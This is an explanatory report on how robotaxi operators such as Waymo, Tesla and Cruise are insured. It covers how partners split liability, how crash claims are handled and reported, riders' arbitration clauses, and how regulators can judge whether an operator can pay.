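Pony.ai and WeRide, two Chinese robotaxi companies, are listed in New York and Hong Kong, so they publish more about their finances than Waymo does. China requires at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000) of cover for each test car, whereas California requires $5 million for the whole company.

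The listed companies will need different insurance as they expand abroad. Uber and WeRide obtained Spain's first national permit for Level 4 cars in September 2026, according to a headline by Browning. Spain, like other EU countries, requires motor insurance with minimum injury limits of several million euros, so WeRide cannot simply extend its Chinese cover. Roles would again be split, since a single crash could involve a Chinese developer, an American app and a European insurer.

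### How partners divide the bill

An injured person can usually claim against any company that was at fault. Partners then use contracts to decide who bears the cost in the end. Three terms do most of this work:

- An indemnity clause is one company's promise to bear another's losses. It is worth only as much as the company that gives it can pay.
- Naming a partner on a policy, as an "additional insured", lets the partner use that policy directly. The partner usually shares the existing limit and does not get a fresh one.
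- A waiver of subrogation stops an insurer that has paid a claim from recovering the money from a partner who was at fault. The insurer normally has to agree to it before the crash.

Suppose a fleet manager's technician knocks a robotaxi's radar out of line during cleaning. The developer's software should notice the error but doesn't, and the car causes a $3 million injury. A jury blames the developer for 70% and the fleet manager for 30%. The injured person collects the whole amount from the developer and its insurers, as some states allow. The final split depends on the contract:

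| Contract between the two companies | Developer and its insurers | Fleet manager and its insurers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special terms | $2.1 million | $900,000 |
| Developer indemnifies the manager for any crash while the ADS is driving | $3 million | $0 |
| Manager indemnifies the developer for any loss connected with its work | $0 | $3 million |
| Developer and its insurer waive recovery from the manager | $3 million | $0 |

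The third contract is risky for both sides. A small cleaning firm with a $1 million policy could not pay $3 million, so the developer would still bear most of the loss. Some states also refuse to enforce a promise to cover another company's own carelessness unless the contract is very explicit.

In the last row, if only the insurer had waived its rights, the developer could still try to recover any retention it had paid. In the earlier example, the manager could then face a demand for up to $500,000 despite believing that the waiver had settled everything.

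Waymo reportedly keeps responsibility for its driving system on Uber in Austin and Atlanta. This resembles the second contract, but how far it protects Uber depends on the wording. A clause covering only software faults would leave Uber exposed to claims about bad maintenance. Uber would be protected even from its own depot's mistakes if the clause covered every crash while the software was driving, though Waymo would presumably want something in return. The two companies' indemnities and limits are not public.

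Fortune (2025) reported that Moove, which finances and manages fleets, worked with Waymo in Phoenix and Miami and would charge and clean its cars in London. It also reported that Lyft, Uber and Avis did some of Waymo's operational work in the US. A sensible contract would require each of these firms to insure against accidents in its own depots and to log every repair, because Waymo cannot recover money for a misaligned radar without showing who last worked on it.

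Waymo installs its system in vehicles from other manufacturers, including Jaguar, so responsibility also has to be divided between the developer and the carmaker. Supply contracts would normally make the carmaker responsible for the brakes, steering and airbags, and the developer for what it added. Responsibility is harder to assign when a failure involves both, for example if the software commands full braking and the car responds late. Both companies would want their own recording of that command. If the contract does not specify whose recording counts, they may have to hire experts to resolve the dispute even after the injured person has been paid.

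Owners and lenders also want protection. The Graves Amendment, a 2005 federal law, generally stops people from suing a car leasing company just because it owns the car, unless the company was itself careless. A lender usually asks to be paid first from the insurance money if the car it financed is destroyed. Waymo's reported $5 billion loan could therefore lead to insurance conditions unrelated to injured people.

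These contracts also have to outlast the partnership. Uber said in June 2026 that it had wound down its Waymo service in Phoenix and would announce a new partner (Lung, 2026, *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix*). Arizona generally gives an injured person two years to sue, so a rider hurt shortly before the service ended could file a claim in 2028. If Waymo's policy covers crashes during the policy year, Uber's protection should still apply. Under a "claims-made" policy, which covers claims that arrive while it is in force, Uber would need Waymo to keep renewing the cover or buy an extension for late claims.

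### Private owners who lend their cars

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has said since 2019 that Tesla owners will be able to add their cars to its robotaxi network. This would let Tesla expand its fleet without buying more cars, but it would complicate the insurance for every car.

An owner in Dallas might drive to work with FSD (Supervised), then lend the car to Tesla's network until evening. During the commute, the owner is the driver and their personal policy applies. Once the car accepts a ride, that policy will probably stop applying, and Tesla, as the company taking the bookings, would probably have to provide the $1 million of coverage that Texas requires.

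Tesla could not easily use a Texas self-insurance certificate for these cars, because they would be registered in their owners' names. A fleet policy covering both Tesla and the owner looks like the simplest solution. The policy needs to cover the owner because some mistakes would still be the owner's, such as lending out a car with bald tyres.

A gap in coverage is most likely between uses. For example, the car might be driving itself home empty after its last passenger, with no new request. The owner's insurer could treat that trip as business use, while the network's policy might apply only when the car is available for rides. An owner would want written confirmation that one policy starts when the other stops, and an app record of the time that happened.

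Liability cover would not pay for damage to the owner's car, which might still have a loan on it. Tesla would need to insure the car during network use or persuade owners to accept the loss. Owners who later disagreed with Tesla might not get a jury trial, because its purchase agreement requires arbitration and bars class actions, according to Changing Lanes. An injured cyclist could still sue because they have not signed that agreement.

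### New insurance products

Insurers have begun selling products for automated vehicles, though they serve quite different customers.

| Product | Who it serves | How it differs from an ordinary policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lemonade's rate for Tesla drivers | Private owners | Costs about 50% less per mile while Full Self-Driving is on |
| Marsh and Apollo programme | Companies with self-driving cars on Uber | Covers several partners under one master policy |
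| Allianz's work for Waymo | A single fleet operator | Brings together motor and product liability, claims handling and research |
| Tokio Marine's AI robot insurance | Businesses that use robots | Also pays for replacement workers or substitute robots |

The Lemonade discount reported by PYMNTS is for a system that a person must supervise. If the normal price were 8 cents a mile, an owner who drove 1,000 miles a month and used Full Self-Driving for 600 of them would pay $56 instead of $80. The driver remains responsible for the car, and Lemonade is betting that the driver and software together will crash less, so the discount is weak evidence of what an insurer would charge for the same car with nobody in it.

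Setting the rate is the hard part of per-mile pricing for robotaxi fleets. Goldman Sachs expects insurance costs to fall from about 50 cents a mile in 2025 to 23 cents in 2040, according to Rogelberg. A robotaxi that drives 50,000 miles a year would cost $25,000 to insure at the 2025 rate and $11,500 at the 2040 rate.

Both of Goldman's figures are far above the earlier liability estimate of about 2.4 cents a mile for a 20,000-car fleet with Waymo's claim rates. The estimate for a 30-car start-up priced like a human driver was about 29 cents. Goldman's figures may include damage to the vehicle itself and a margin for severe verdicts, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a large operator with a strong record would have good reason to negotiate its own rate instead of accepting a market-wide one, or to keep most of the risk.

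A more precise contract could charge different rates for freeway miles, miles with a rider aboard and miles on newly released software. This would reward an operator for testing updates on a few cars first. It would also give the operator a reason to dispute how miles are classified, so the insurer would need the right to audit the driving logs.

None of the three vehicle products in the table clearly covers the fares a robotaxi operator loses when it grounds its fleet after a software fault. Tokio Marine's robot cover, which PYMNTS says costs about 20% more than conventional industrial insurance, covers a similar loss for factories by paying for substitute labour when a machine is out of service. An insurer might be reluctant to sell such cover cheaply to robotaxi operators, since one fault could stop thousands of cars at once. Without it, an operator bears the cost of grounding its fleet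 and may hesitate to do so, which could leave the liability insurer with more crashes to pay for.

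## Handling a claim from crash to payment

Injured people rarely see the arrangement between an operator and its insurers, but it determines who answers their letters and who decides what settlement to offer. Suppose the junction crash from the earlier example, which gave the rider a concussion and broke the other driver's wrist, happens in Austin.

| Step | An outside insurer pays | The operator pays from its own funds |
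| --- | --- | --- |
| Receiving the claim | The insurer's claims department | The operator's claims office, or a firm it hires |
| Investigating | An adjuster, who needs the car's logs from the operator | The operator, which already has the logs |
| Deciding to settle | Usually the insurer, up to the policy limit | The operator |
| Hearing complaints about delay | The state insurance department | Usually nobody, short of a court or arbitrator |

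The right-hand column applies to most claims against an operator with a large retention, because they stay below the retention. If a licensed insurer fronts for the operator's captive, the claimant still has an insurer to complain to.

### At the scene

Under Texas Senate Bill 2807, a robotaxi or someone acting for it has the same duties after a collision as any driver. A driver must stop, check whether anyone needs help, give their details and their insurer's name, and stay until this is done. With nobody at the wheel, the company's support staff have to do most of this remotely.

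A robotaxi can make mistakes even when stopping after a crash. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi braked hard but ran over a pedestrian whom a hit-and-run driver had thrown into its path, then pulled over for safety with her still underneath, according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Pays More Than $8 Million in Robotaxi Settlement* (2024). Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a minor collision, but a human driver would be expected to check for an injured person first.

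In *How Insurance Coverage Works for Tesla Robotaxi Accidents in Texas*, Reyes (2026) advises riders to call 911, report the crash in the app and take a screenshot of the trip. The screenshot helps prove that the $1 million coverage minimum for rides in Texas applied. The other driver has no trip screen, so they should photograph the robotaxi's plate and note the exact time, which a lawyer can later match to the dispatch log.

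### The federal crash report

Whoever pays the claim, the operator must report certain crashes to NHTSA if the automated driving system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. According to a 2026 federal filing on omb.report, the operator has five days from learning of the crash to report it if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, if the car hit a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed.

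These reports can give an injured person a free account of the crash, but the amount of detail depends on the company. Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's guide to an earlier version of the order, lists three things that a company may claim are confidential:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for
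- the written narrative

Waymo's crash narratives are public. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from Atlanta in October 2026, with only the day and street names missing. The narrative describes a speeding car that hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped for it.

Tesla had withheld the narratives of all 15 robotaxi crashes it had reported by mid-March 2026, according to Changing Lanes. The accounts it later released included the six crashes in which someone else hit a stationary Tesla, so it had also been withholding facts in its own favour.

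A company's first crash report may also be incomplete. Tesla initially listed one robotaxi crash as "property damage only" (Fortune, 2026). NHTSA counts the latest version of each report, so a lawyer should compare it with the earlier ones. NHTSA has also found that some companies confused automated driving systems with Level 2 driver assistance on their forms, which could lead a claimant to the wrong defendant.

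Cruise's reporting was much worse. The California Public Utilities Commission alleged that Cruise had covered up its robotaxi's dragging of a pedestrian for more than two weeks, according to Fortune (2024). Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It also agreed to a $1.5 million NHTSA penalty, as Baller Alert's *Robotaxi Lawsuits* reports, and the California commission fined it $112,500. The dragging was probably the most valuable part of the pedestrian's claim, because without it, the hit-and-run driver could have appeared responsible for most of her injuries.

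### Preserving the recordings

Senate Bill 2807 requires a recording device in the car but does not set how long the company must keep the data. Under state law, anyone other than the vehicle's owner generally needs the owner's consent or a court order to retrieve it. Reyes warns that companies may overwrite digital data if nobody asks them to keep it, so the injured driver's lawyer should quickly send a preservation letter, a formal request to keep the evidence.

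Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, a guide for lawyers who represent injured people, recommends that the letter cover:

1. sensor data and camera video from the car
2. remote assistance logs
3. safety and investigation reports

A rider can also request recordings from inside the car. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice* lists cabin camera and sound detection data among the information the company collects from early riders, which makes it harder for Tesla to claim that no such data existed.

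Cowan expects companies to object that the material is privileged or a trade secret. A judge can protect trade secrets with a protective order, which lets the lawyers see the documents but not publish them. Cowan goes too far in dismissing the privilege objection altogether. Routine safety reports are usually available to the other side, but a report that engineers write for the company's lawyers because of a lawsuit may well be privileged.

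Companies also have commercial reasons to resist sharing crash data. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of self-driving companies who work with crash and near-crash data. The employees regarded the safety knowledge in this data as a competitive advantage, and sharing the data could be contentious even between teams in the same company.

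An outside insurer has a reason to secure the recordings because it may want to recover money from a parts supplier. When the operator pays its own claims, the company that holds the evidence also decides the claim. The main safeguard is then the court's power to penalise a company that destroys or hides data, as the judge did with Tesla in the Benavides case.

### Notice to whoever pays

The injured driver next has to find out where to send the claim. California's collision form for autonomous vehicles may help. The form from a 2021 Cruise crash, which Sandhaus and colleagues reproduce, has space for the company to name its insurer or surety, or to indicate that it has a certificate of self-insurance.

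If an insurer receives the claim, state rules usually set deadlines for acknowledging and investigating it, and the driver can complain to the insurance department about delays. The department usually has no such authority over a company that pays its own claims. In Texas, the state can cancel a self-insurance certificate over an unpaid judgment, but that doesn't help someone who is still waiting for an offer.

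The injured driver can also claim on their own policy, if it covers medical costs or repairs, and let their insurer seek repayment from the operator. This gives them an insurer to complain to even if the operator self-insures, and is probably the quickest way to get the car fixed.

An operator must notify its insurers of a crash promptly, but one with a large retention can easily neglect to. Suppose its claims office values a driver's broken wrist at $60,000 and handles the claim itself under a $500,000 retention. A year later, the driver has permanent nerve damage and wants $900,000, and only then does the excess insurer hear of the crash. The insurer may send a reservation of rights, a letter warning that it may refuse to pay even though it is handling the claim for now.

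In many states, including Texas, an insurer generally cannot refuse a claim because of late notice unless it shows that the delay harmed it. Losing the chance to interview witnesses or download logs could count as harm. An operator can avoid such disputes by telling all its insurers about every crash that sends someone to a hospital, including insurers that will probably never pay.

### Riders and everyone else

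The other driver can normally sue in court, but the rider probably agreed not to. Waymo's terms of service send most disputes with riders to a private arbitrator (Waymo, 2023), and Cowan found that they still required arbitration on March 22, 2026. Tesla's *FSD (Supervised) Rideshare Terms of Service*, which cover rides with a human driver supervising, have a similar clause.

| | Waymo, October 2023 terms | Tesla, rides with a safety driver |
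| --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs the arbitration | JAMS | American Arbitration Association |
| What the rider pays to start | Up to $250 | The filing fee, which Tesla refunds if the rider wins |
| How to opt out | Email within 30 days of first accepting | Letter within 30 days of accepting |
| Small claims court | Allowed | Allowed |
| Cap on liability | The fare, except for injuries from Waymo's negligence or a defect, among other exceptions | The fare or $100, whichever is more, with no stated exception for injuries |
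| Punitive damages | Not specifically excluded | Excluded |

Tesla also requires written notice of the dispute and a 60-day wait before arbitration. Courts often refuse to enforce a cap as low as $100 for a serious injury, but a rider could have to spend time and money challenging it. In both cases, a regular customer will usually have missed the opt-out deadline long before any crash.

Tesla's driverless Robotaxi service has separate terms. In June 2025 they excluded indirect and punitive damages, according to a passage quoted on Slashdot. The clause for supervised rides covers disputes about "any aspect of the relationship" with Tesla, so the company could try to apply it to a Robotaxi rider who had accepted it on an earlier supervised ride.

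Courts have begun to enforce these arbitration clauses. Gino Wilkins, a Cruise employee, sued after being injured while riding in one of its cars as a customer. The trial court refused to send the case to arbitration, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in July 2026 because Cruise's app had given users clear enough notice of the terms, according to LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* (2026).

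Under Waymo's arbitration clause, the arbitrator can award whatever a court could, but there is no jury and the proceedings are confidential. Operators and insurers therefore have less reason to fear a verdict like the one in Benavides when a rider brings the claim than when a pedestrian does. Confidentiality also keeps injured riders from learning what similar claims were worth.

Some people are neither clearly riders nor clearly outsiders:

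- **Guests.** Waymo applies its terms to people who ride on someone else's booking. Cowan expects enforcement to depend on facts such as whether the guest knew of the terms, rode often or was a child.
- **Account holders outside the car.** A cyclist with a Waymo account might have to answer the argument that a collision with a Waymo is a dispute about its "Services". A court could well find that far-fetched, but the cyclist should expect the company to try it.
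- **People who book through another app.** Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* require arbitration of injury claims. Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides*, for Uber customers who get a Motional robotaxi, adds its own arbitration agreement and keeps Uber's terms in force. One crash could therefore lead to two arbitrations.

Uber has argued that its terms also bind third parties who bring claims over the use of its services. In a case before the Ventura County Superior Court, it cited seven trial court rulings in its favour, but such rulings do not bind other judges.

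### Deciding who was at fault

The adjuster or the operator's claims staff now compare the logs with the police report and witness accounts. In the junction crash, the robotaxi turned across the other car's path, so the main question might be whether that car was speeding.

If the operator is paying the claim itself, its staff judge their own company's product. The injured driver doesn't have to accept the result, but needs a lawyer and probably an engineer to challenge it. For a broken wrist, that could cost more than the disputed amount. Operators may settle small claims quickly because a dispute could cost them more than the disputed amount too.

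Control of the logs matters most when the two sides disagree about whether the software was driving. On June 18, 2026, a privately owned Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila. According to the lawsuit, the driver told police that a driver-assistance system was on. Claims Journal's *Tesla Sued After Woman Killed by Car Crashing into Her House* (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that it was off, without providing evidence. Such a dispute is less likely for a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat, although a remote operator could have been driving.

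A federal investigation can give claimants evidence they could not afford to gather themselves. On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo hit a 9-year-old crossing the street in a Santa Monica school zone, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents. Five days later, the company's crash report prompted NHTSA to open a defect investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). Federal law keeps the NTSB's conclusions about the cause of a crash out of damages trials, but lawyers can generally use the facts its investigators collect.

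Blaming the software can cause another delay if the operator has separate motor and product insurers. Each may reserve the right to deny coverage and suggest that the other should pay, and the claimant usually receives letters for months without an offer. The claimant's practical option is to press the claim against the operator, which owes the money whichever policy applies. This dispute can't arise if the operator is fully self-insured, but it can if the operator has excess policies.

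### Settlement or suit

Most car-crash claims end in a settlement, in which the injured driver signs a release giving up further claims and receives a payment. Others may take a share of that payment. If the wrist claim settles for $60,000, a lawyer working for a one-third fee takes $20,000. If the driver's health insurer is also entitled to $10,000 for treatment it paid for, the driver keeps $30,000.

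When an outside insurer handles the claim, the policy limit affects the negotiation. Suppose the wrist injury turns out to be permanent and the driver's lawyer offers to settle for the $1 million limit. If the insurer unreasonably refuses and a jury awards $3 million, Texas law can make the insurer pay the whole $3 million. A self-insured operator that refuses the same offer risks only its own money, so the driver's lawyer has less leverage.

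An operator may also settle to avoid a public trial. Cruise settled with the pedestrian within months of the crash. Claims Journal's figure of $8 million to $12 million came from one unnamed person, but Mathews (2024), in *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*, reported that Fortune had independently verified it. By the time of the settlement, General Motors had cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion and replaced nearly all its managers. Against losses of that size, Cruise could easily have justified paying an extra million or two to avoid a trial.

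A cyclist, Jenifer Hanki, is suing Waymo for negligence and product liability. According to Baller Alert, she alleges that on February 16, 2025, a passenger in a stopped Waymo in San Francisco opened a door into her path, and that she hit the door and was thrown into a second Waymo moving into the bike lane. She says Waymo's Safe Exit system failed to warn the passenger. Her lawyers, Bay Area Bicycle Law (2025), are also seeking punitive damages. She had not proved the allegations in court as of October 2026.

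Tesla settled a suit in June 2026 over an Arizona pedestrian's death in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*), but that crash did not involve a robotaxi. A fired manager is suing Tesla over its robotaxi service, accusing the company of overextending the safety operators who oversee the cars (Campbell, 2026, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). The suit is not an injury claim, but injured people could use the allegation, if it holds up, to argue that Tesla ran the service carelessly.

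A request for punitive damages can create a conflict between the operator and its insurer. California does not let insurers pay them, so Waymo itself would owe Hanki any such award, however much cover it had. The insurer usually first raises the problem in a letter telling the operator that the policy excludes part of the claim and that it may want its own lawyer. The operator then has a strong reason to settle, while the insurer may prefer a trial if it thinks the claim for ordinary compensation is weak.

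### Recovering money from others

How much the insurer or self-insured operator can recover from anyone else at fault depends on state law. Suppose a human driver and a robotaxi together cause a pedestrian $4 million in medical costs and lost wages and $6 million in pain and suffering. In California, each defendant can owe the full $4 million but only its own share of the $6 million. In Texas, a defendant more than 50% responsible can owe the full $10 million, and others owe only their share.

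| Operator's share of the fault | Operator could owe in California | Operator could owe in Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | $7.6 million | $10 million |
| 40% | $6.4 million | $4 million |

At 60%, the operator's fair share is $6 million, so it could seek $1.6 million from the human driver in California and $4 million in Texas. It would rarely collect that much, because few drivers carry that much insurance. Cruise may have had nobody to seek money from, since the driver who first hit the pedestrian had fled and the police were still investigating in May 2024.

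Riders face the same shortage when another driver causes the crash. On July 26, 2026, a car hit a pedestrian in Los Angeles, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. Waymo reported that the pedestrian was seriously injured and that both riders alleged injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. If the driver had only minimum cover, the pedestrian's claim could use up much of it, and the riders might then need uninsured or underinsured motorist cover. A rider who argued that the Waymo should have avoided the car would have to overcome a clause in Waymo's terms releasing the company from claims over third parties' acts.

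Waymo could also seek money from its customers, because its 2023 terms require riders to reimburse it for losses from their negligence or their guests' actions. In a case like Hanki's, the company could try to pass part of the cost to the person who booked the ride. It would have to weigh that against the bad publicity of suing a passenger over a door that its own system was supposed to make safe.

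When the operator and its insurers have each paid part of a loss, they must also divide any money they recover. Many excess policies require the top layer to be repaid first. If the $3 million brain injury in the earlier example led to a $1.6 million recovery, the excess insurer would get back its $1.5 million and the primary insurer would get $100,000. The operator would recover none of its $500,000 retention, so it may have little reason to spend its engineers' time on the case unless the policy requires it to cooperate.

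## Judging whether an operator can pay

A successful claim is worth only what the operator, its insurers and anyone who has guaranteed its debts can pay. A business partner can check this before the service starts and refuse to sign until it has seen the policies. A state regulator can ask for whatever its statute allows. Cities often have the least say. Austin mainly coordinates and plans for emergencies, according to Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat*, and Tesla did not need Texas's approval to add Cybercabs to its fleet there.

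Whoever does the review should ask six questions in this order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later answers worthless:

1. Which legal entity holds the permit?
2. Has its parent company guaranteed its debts?
3. Is the policy limit high enough for a plausible worst crash?
4. Can the company pay its retention in cash, more than once?
5. What do the policies exclude?
6. Who pays if the operator or its insurer fails?

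Two invented applicants show how the answers can differ from what their names suggest.

| | Subsidiary of a very large company | Start-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars | 600 | 30 |
| Its own cash | $15 million | $2 million |
| Parent's guarantee | None in writing | No parent |
| First part of each loss | $10 million retention | $50,000 deductible |
| Insurance per crash | $100 million above the retention | $5 million |
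| Insurer | Licensed in the state | Surplus lines |

### The permit holder and its parent

Axios reports that Tesla Robotaxi LLC holds the Texas authorization for Tesla's robotaxis. The owner of a limited liability company does not normally have to pay the company's debts. An injured person could still sue Tesla itself over a defect in the car or its software, but might be able to sue only the subsidiary over a depot worker's carelessness. Applicants do not have to state on the Texas application what they own or whether a parent company would pay their debts.

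The reviewer should check that the same company appears on the permit, the vehicle registrations and the insurance policies. A mismatch can leave a car without cover even if every document is genuine. In Texas, for example, a self-insurance certificate covers only the company named on the registration.

Courts sometimes make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but this is rare and takes a long lawsuit. A written guarantee from the parent avoids the dispute. It should cover settlements as well as judgments, let the state or the injured person enforce it, and keep covering past crashes after the parent withdraws it. The last term matters because a parent that still has plenty of money can give up on a business. According to Changing Lanes, General Motors had lost more than $10 billion on Cruise over eight years before Cruise shut down.

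Without a guarantee, the reviewer should leave the parent's wealth out of the calculation and judge the invented subsidiary on its $15 million.

### The limit and the retention

Cruise's settlement of $8 million to $12 million is a reasonable test of whether an operator can pay a claim from one badly injured person, and the $129 million compensation award in Benavides is a test of whether it can pay an extreme verdict. The next table applies both tests to the two applicants. It assumes that each company can spend all its cash on claims, which is generous, and that the excess insurer owes nothing until the subsidiary has paid its retention.

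| Loss in one year | Left unpaid by the subsidiary | Left unpaid by the start-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One crash costing $12 million | $0 | About $5 million |
| Two crashes costing $12 million each | $7 million | About $12 million |
| One crash costing $129 million | $14 million | About $122 million |

Paying the retention on the first crash uses up $10 million of the subsidiary's cash, so it cannot pay the retention on the second, and the insurer above may refuse to pay its $2 million. A fleet-wide software fault could cause two such crashes in a week. The subsidiary could solve this by replacing the retention with a deductible, because the insurer would then have to pay the injured person first. A guarantee from the parent company would eliminate both of the subsidiary's shortfalls, if the parent could pay.

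The start-up can easily afford its deductible, but it needs more excess cover. Its $5 million limit would satisfy California and is five times what Texas requires during a ride, but it would cover less than half of a $12 million injury. The limit per crash should not depend on fleet size, because a pedestrian's injuries cost the same whichever company's car causes them. Any yearly limit should rise with the fleet, since more cars can have more crashes.

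State certificates do not replace these checks. A start-up with $2 million in cash that spends $1 million a month would pass the Texas self-insurance test with two months of money left. The certificate lasts 36 months, and the audit behind it can be a year old at the start, so the accounts could be four years out of date by the end.

### Exclusions and insolvency

A reviewer should read the policy itself, because a certificate of insurance shows limits and dates but few exclusions. Besides the software and cyber exclusions discussed earlier, the reviewer should check whether legal costs count against the limit and whether the policy still pays if a car turns out to break federal safety rules. Axios reports that federal regulators are investigating Tesla's certification that the Cybercab meets those rules, and a city or partner would want to know before the investigation ends whether the policy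 would still pay.

Every state has a guaranty fund that pays certain claims when an insurance company fails. According to *How prevalent are insurance insolvencies?*, from the funds' national association, NCIGF, these funds pay claims on policies from licensed insurers but do not pay non-policy claims or the claims of self-insured groups. A self-insured operator has issued no policy, so if it fails, the funds do not pay the people it injured.

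| Who fails | Where the injured person can turn |
| --- | --- |
| A self-insured operator | The operator's remaining assets, shared with other creditors, and perhaps the person's own motor policy |
| An operator with a sound insurer | The insurer, though a large unpaid retention may lead to a dispute |
| A licensed insurer | The guaranty fund up to its cap, then the operator |
| A captive or surplus lines insurer | Usually only the operator, unless a licensed insurer fronted the policy |

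The fund's help is also limited. NCIGF's *2025 Summary of Property and Casualty Insurance Guaranty Fund Statutes* (2025) lists a cap of $300,000 per claim in Hawaii, Idaho and Indiana and $500,000 in Illinois and Iowa. The start-up's policy would probably get no help, because the funds cover only licensed insurers and surplus lines companies generally do not belong to them. New operators with an unusual risk are the most likely to have to buy from surplus lines companies. NCIGF notes that the funds also don't cover surety bonds, which California accepts as proof that an operator can pay.

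If a self-insured operator goes bankrupt, people injured in a crash may be able to claim on their own car insurance. The California Courts of Appeal (1984) held that Golden State, a self-insured company, no longer counted as self-insured once it was insolvent and bankrupt. Its vehicles were therefore uninsured, and the injured family could claim on their own Auto Club policy. The ruling would not help a pedestrian without car insurance, and uninsured-motorist cover is often much smaller than a serious claim.

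A state could create a fund to pay claims against self-insurers that fail. Maine already has one for workers' compensation, meant to pay claims without excessive delay and spare claimants a loss when a self-insurer becomes insolvent, according to the Maine Legislature's *Maine Self-Insurance Guarantee Association*. Robotaxi companies would probably dislike paying for one another's failures, and a fund with only four or five members could not cover the claims if the largest failed.

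Neither applicant passes as it stands when judged on all six questions. The subsidiary needs a guarantee or a deductible, and the start-up needs a higher limit and preferably a licensed insurer for at least the first layer.

### Why a company that cannot pay takes too little care

A company that cannot pay for the harm it might cause can leave victims unpaid. It also has too little reason to prevent that harm, as Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. In his example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so they will treat the accident as if it were a $30,000 one.

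In the notation of Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, the best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)h

where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm. Someone whose assets y are smaller than h will minimise x + p(x)y instead. They spend less on care, and they may start a dangerous activity that they would have avoided if they had to pay for all its harm.

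Suppose the start-up, with its $2 million, has a 1% chance each year of a $10 million crash. Extra testing would cost $30,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%. That would prevent $50,000 of expected harm a year, so the testing is worth doing. But an uninsured start-up can lose only its $2 million, so the testing would save it just $10,000 a year, and on money alone it would skip the testing.

This model leaves out some pressures on a real company. A robotaxi company can lose its permit, its investors and its partners after a bad crash, whatever happens in court. Changing Lanes blames Cruise's end on its lack of candour with California's regulator and calls the settlement and the state fine trivial by comparison. These pressures are weakest on a company that is about to run out of money anyway, which may be tempted to launch before its cars are ready.

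### What minimum cover repairs

Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for more of the expected harm in advance, through its premium. Whether it also makes the company more careful depends on what the insurer can see. The table shows how much the start-up would save by paying for the extra testing, assuming premiums equal expected claims.

| Cover | Saving if the insurer lowers the premium for testing | Saving if the premium stays the same |
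| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| $5 million | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| $10 million | $50,000 | $0 |

The testing costs $30,000, so the start-up would have a financial reason to do it only if it had more than $4 million of cover and its insurer rewarded the testing. The $1 million that Texas requires would not be enough. If the insurer cannot tell whether the start-up did the testing, full cover removes that reason, because the insurer would pay for the whole crash.

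Minimum cover fairly reliably pays victims up to the limit, but no further, and discourages companies from running cars whose expected harm exceeds what the business is worth. It improves safety only when the insurer can see how careful the operator is and set the premium accordingly.

A state could instead require minimum assets. This does not weaken an operator's motive to take care, and Shavell finds that it can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful the insured party is. But it would shut out a small company that could easily afford a premium for the harm it is likely to cause. A regulator that demanded $12 million in assets would reject the start-up however safe its cars were.

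Insurance rules matter most for people outside the car. Shavell notes that customers can consider a product's risks when deciding whether to buy it, which gives the company a reason to reduce them. But riders know little about an operator's software or insurance, and a cyclist hit by a robotaxi never chose to deal with the company.

### Whether insurers push operators towards safety

Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility*, judge that the threat of negligence claims has probably had a modest influence on the safety of human drivers, mainly through premiums that partly reflect driving history.

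Robotaxi insurers could do better, because the cars record what they do and one company decides how all of them drive. An insurer can check whether a car has a backup braking system or the operator completed a set of tests, but it would have more trouble judging whether remote staff are well trained or managers ignore warnings. Shavell makes the same distinction for a nuclear plant, where an insurer may find it hard to judge how well the company trains its operators.

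Claims history is a poor guide to the safety of the companies that most need pressure from insurers. At Waymo's claim rates, a 30-car fleet would have an injury claim about once in eight years, so an insurer has to ask for test results before it sells the policy rather than wait for claims to show that the cars are unsafe. Operators disclose so little about their insurance that outsiders cannot tell whether an insurer has ever delayed a launch. Insurance is a useful addition to safety regulation, but I would not rely on it as a substitute.

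### Making operators accept all liability

The newsletter Changing Lanes proposes that a state give a company a permit only if the company accepts all liability for incidents that happen while its system is driving. The injured person would deal with one company, which could recover money from its suppliers later. Changing Lanes also describes the condition as an easy test for regulators who cannot judge the engineering, since a company that trusts its system should be willing to accept the liability.

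The judgment-proof problem weakens this test, because a company with almost nothing to lose risks little by accepting unlimited liability. The start-up could sign as readily as Waymo, but crash victims could still collect only from its $2 million and its insurance policy. Solvency would also matter more under such a condition than it does under negligence law. Shavell explains that under negligence, a company can avoid liability altogether by taking proper care, which gives even a thinly funded one a strong reason to do so. A company that has to pay regardless of care can't avoid liability this way. A permit condition of this kind should therefore come with the six checks.

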